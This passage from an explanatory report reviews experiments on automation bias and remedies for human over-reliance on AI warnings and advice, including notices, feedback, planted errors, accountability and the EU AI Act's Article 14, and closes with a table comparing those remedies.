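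The third experiment repeated the second with new participants, and the benefit almost disappeared. People who read the notice made errors on 32% of the samples, not significantly fewer than the 35% among people who used the AI without a notice. People who worked without the AI made errors on only 4%. Vicente and Matute still see some protection, because after the AI was switched off, people who had read the notice made errors on 15% of these samples, not significantly more than the 6% among people who had never had the AI. But 15% was also not significantly lower than the 24% among people who had used the AI without a notice, so this is weak evidence that the notice helped.

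The task also made it easy for a notice to work because anyone who looked carefully could see the right answer. On harder cases, a reviewer who becomes more suspicious may also reject true warnings.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on people using chatbots for tasks and found that general notices had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they covered. In one trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people solve logic and estimation problems with a chatbot. A permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

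Blanchard and colleagues suggest this is because a notice directly affects only the first of four steps a person has to take: doubting an answer, deciding to check it, checking it successfully and then changing their decision.

More specific notices seem to work better. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), whom the review cites, told people where an AI tended to fail, which helped them detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three kinds of task. Suppose that 20 of the engineer's 40 reports are about missing input checks, and one of those is false. The other 20 are about timing faults, and seven of those are false. If the engineer checks eight reports at random, they will find 1.6 false ones on average. If they know that the timing reports are less reliable and check eight of those instead, they will find 2.8 on average.

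### Deciding before seeing the warning

Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, could reduce over-reliance on AI suggestions about nutrition. But when over-reliance falls, people may also use less of the good advice. The physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing a failing AI's answers did no better than those who saw its answers first.

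People who write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two, but this helps only if their judgement is fairly good and they are prepared to defend it.

An unprejudiced first judgement is harder to get with warnings than with advice on every case, because an engineer who receives only files with reports knows before opening each one that the system has warned about it. The queue would have to mix these files with others and hide which were which. Adding one unreported file for every report would double the work, though it might also reveal some flaws that the system missed.

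### Feedback and planted errors

People can learn which warnings to trust if they find out soon afterwards which ones were true. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, this feedback also made people more likely to follow wrong advice from an adviser that had always been right before.

When the engineer checks a report, they learn whether it was true, but when they dismiss one without checking, they usually learn nothing. The company could correct this by having somebody check one randomly chosen dismissed report a day. Suppose 80% of all reports are true. If 16 of the 20 dismissed reports checked in a month describe real flaws, that is also 80%, so the engineer is choosing which reports to dismiss no better than chance.

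Planted cases provide quicker feedback because whoever plants them already knows the answer. Airports have used them for years in baggage screening. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and after the screener responds, it reveals that the threat was not real. Screeners get practice with objects they would otherwise rarely see, and their supervisors learn how many each screener misses.

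This practice trains people to find threats but not to reject false alarms. Screeners who often see planted weapons might just become more likely to stop any bag, including harmless ones. To train both skills, the company with the code scanner would have to plant false reports as well as real flaws that its scanner had missed.

There is some evidence that such practice could work. The programmers who checked a coding agent's work fixed more planted errors after feedback, though the study had no comparison group. Skitka's lesson about automation errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

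Planted reports also let an employer estimate how often reviewers accept false reports. If the company plants five false reports a week for ten weeks and the engineer accepts ten of the 50, the estimated rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 34%. But adding five false reports to a day's 40, 32 of which are true, lowers the queue's precision from 80% to 71%, which could encourage the engineer to ignore true reports. The company must also withdraw each planted report before anyone acts on it, and the alert at Kenwood shows how a cancellation can fail to reach everyone.

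### Time, accountability and authority

None of these methods will help reviewers who have no time to use them. In the chemical-plant experiments, when most alarms were false, students who could look up the truth judged them almost perfectly, but those who also had a third task ignored most of them. This difference is larger than any notice or explanation has produced, but it depended on a check that always gave the right answer. Open-ended research did not protect Recchia's participants in the same way. Time helps most when a reviewer can run a test or consult a record that does not depend on the AI.

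Accountability can make people check more carefully. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. At work, people often answer for only one kind of mistake. A radiologist who fears being sued for ignoring an AI's mark has a reason to follow every mark, true or false. An employer who wants better judgement would have to review needless actions as well as missed problems.

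Courts have not accepted an AI's error as an excuse. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, and several courts that penalised lawyers for submitting citations an AI had invented. Invented material continued to appear, and one public database listed 1,434 such cases by May 2026. The penalties may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how many cases there would have been without them.

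Holding reviewers fairly accountable requires a record of what they saw. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) recommends that organisations log AI outputs and provide a way to refer important questions to a person. A log that also recorded whether reviewers opened the evidence, and how much time they had, would help distinguish carelessness from an impossible workload.

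Reviewers also need the authority to act on their own judgement. In Allegheny County, a call screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a case with a mandatory score. The rule may prevent hasty dismissals, but it also makes following a false warning easier than rejecting it. The employer could require similar effort for both decisions, for example by asking the engineer to write a one-line reason for either accepting or closing a report. The reason would be most useful if it cited a fact about the file rather than the system's reputation.

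### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the system automatically or too much.

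Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, Article 14 also prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions.

High-risk systems include many AI medical devices and some tools that police use to assess the risk of offending. A company's code scanner would normally not count as high-risk. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Under the original timetable, Article 14 applies from August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already covered, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and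 August 2028 at the latest. Article 14 therefore already applies to the first group under the original dates, but does not yet apply to either group under the proposed ones.

Critics object that knowing an AI makes mistakes is not enough to calibrate people's trust in it, and the experiments support them. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people who received no notice estimated the AI's error rate more accurately than the two groups who received one, yet they followed wrong advice most often. In the third, people with and without the notice estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but still made errors on about a third of the samples where the AI was wrong. They knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but did not apply that knowledge to individual samples.

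Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes,"* found a similar limit with 500 people who considered using chatbots for health questions. Detailed descriptions of the risks lowered trust more than a standard disclaimer did, but they did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The experiment measured attitudes rather than decisions, and people who feel confident about when to rely on a chatbot may still be wrong.

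In the Act's defence, awareness is only one of the abilities listed in Article 14, and the power to override an output is at least as important. The larger weakness is that Article 14 sets no standard for how well overseers must perform. Vicente and Matute note that current laws do not define adequate human supervision or the skills it requires. An employer could meet the requirement on paper with a training course and a notice, without ever finding out whether its reviewers reject false warnings, which planted errors would measure directly.

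Khanna and colleagues criticize Article 13 for a different reason. They read it as requiring explanations of AI recommendations, but in simulations based on their data, it was better to give explanations only when the AI was very confident, or only to less competent doctors. However, the passage they quote requires a system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A reliable indication of when to doubt the AI might meet that requirement better than a persuasive explanation of every case.

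### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect on following true warnings | Effect on following false warnings | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the overall error rate | Little change with a good system, less following of a poor one | Less following of a poor system | Moderate; does not help people choose between warnings |
| Persuasive explanations | More | More | Fairly strong |
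| Evidence without a verdict | More | No measurable increase | One experiment, on difficult fact-checking |
| Confidence scores or zones for each case | Unclear; more cancers found in one study | Unclear | Mixed; depends on whether the scores are accurate |
| Accuracy figure with a traffic light | Not separated from the overall gain | Not separated from the overall gain | One trial with 72 physicians |
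| "Look here" instead of "do this" | Smaller immediate gain, better decisions afterwards | Not tested | One chess experiment |
| General notice about AI error | Little change | Less in some experiments, no change in others | Mixed |
| Description of where the system fails | Better reliance overall | More errors detected | Promising, but few experiments |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | May fall | Sometimes less | Mixed; no benefit when an AI failed badly |
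| Prompt feedback on each decision | More, if the system is good | Less if the system is poor, but possibly more if it is usually right | Moderate |
| Practice on planted errors | Unknown | Probably less | Weak; no comparison group |
| Time for a check that reveals the truth | More | Less | Strong in the laboratory |
| Accountability for both kinds of mistake | Probably more | Probably less | Limited |
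| Authority to override | Unknown | Probably less | Indirect |
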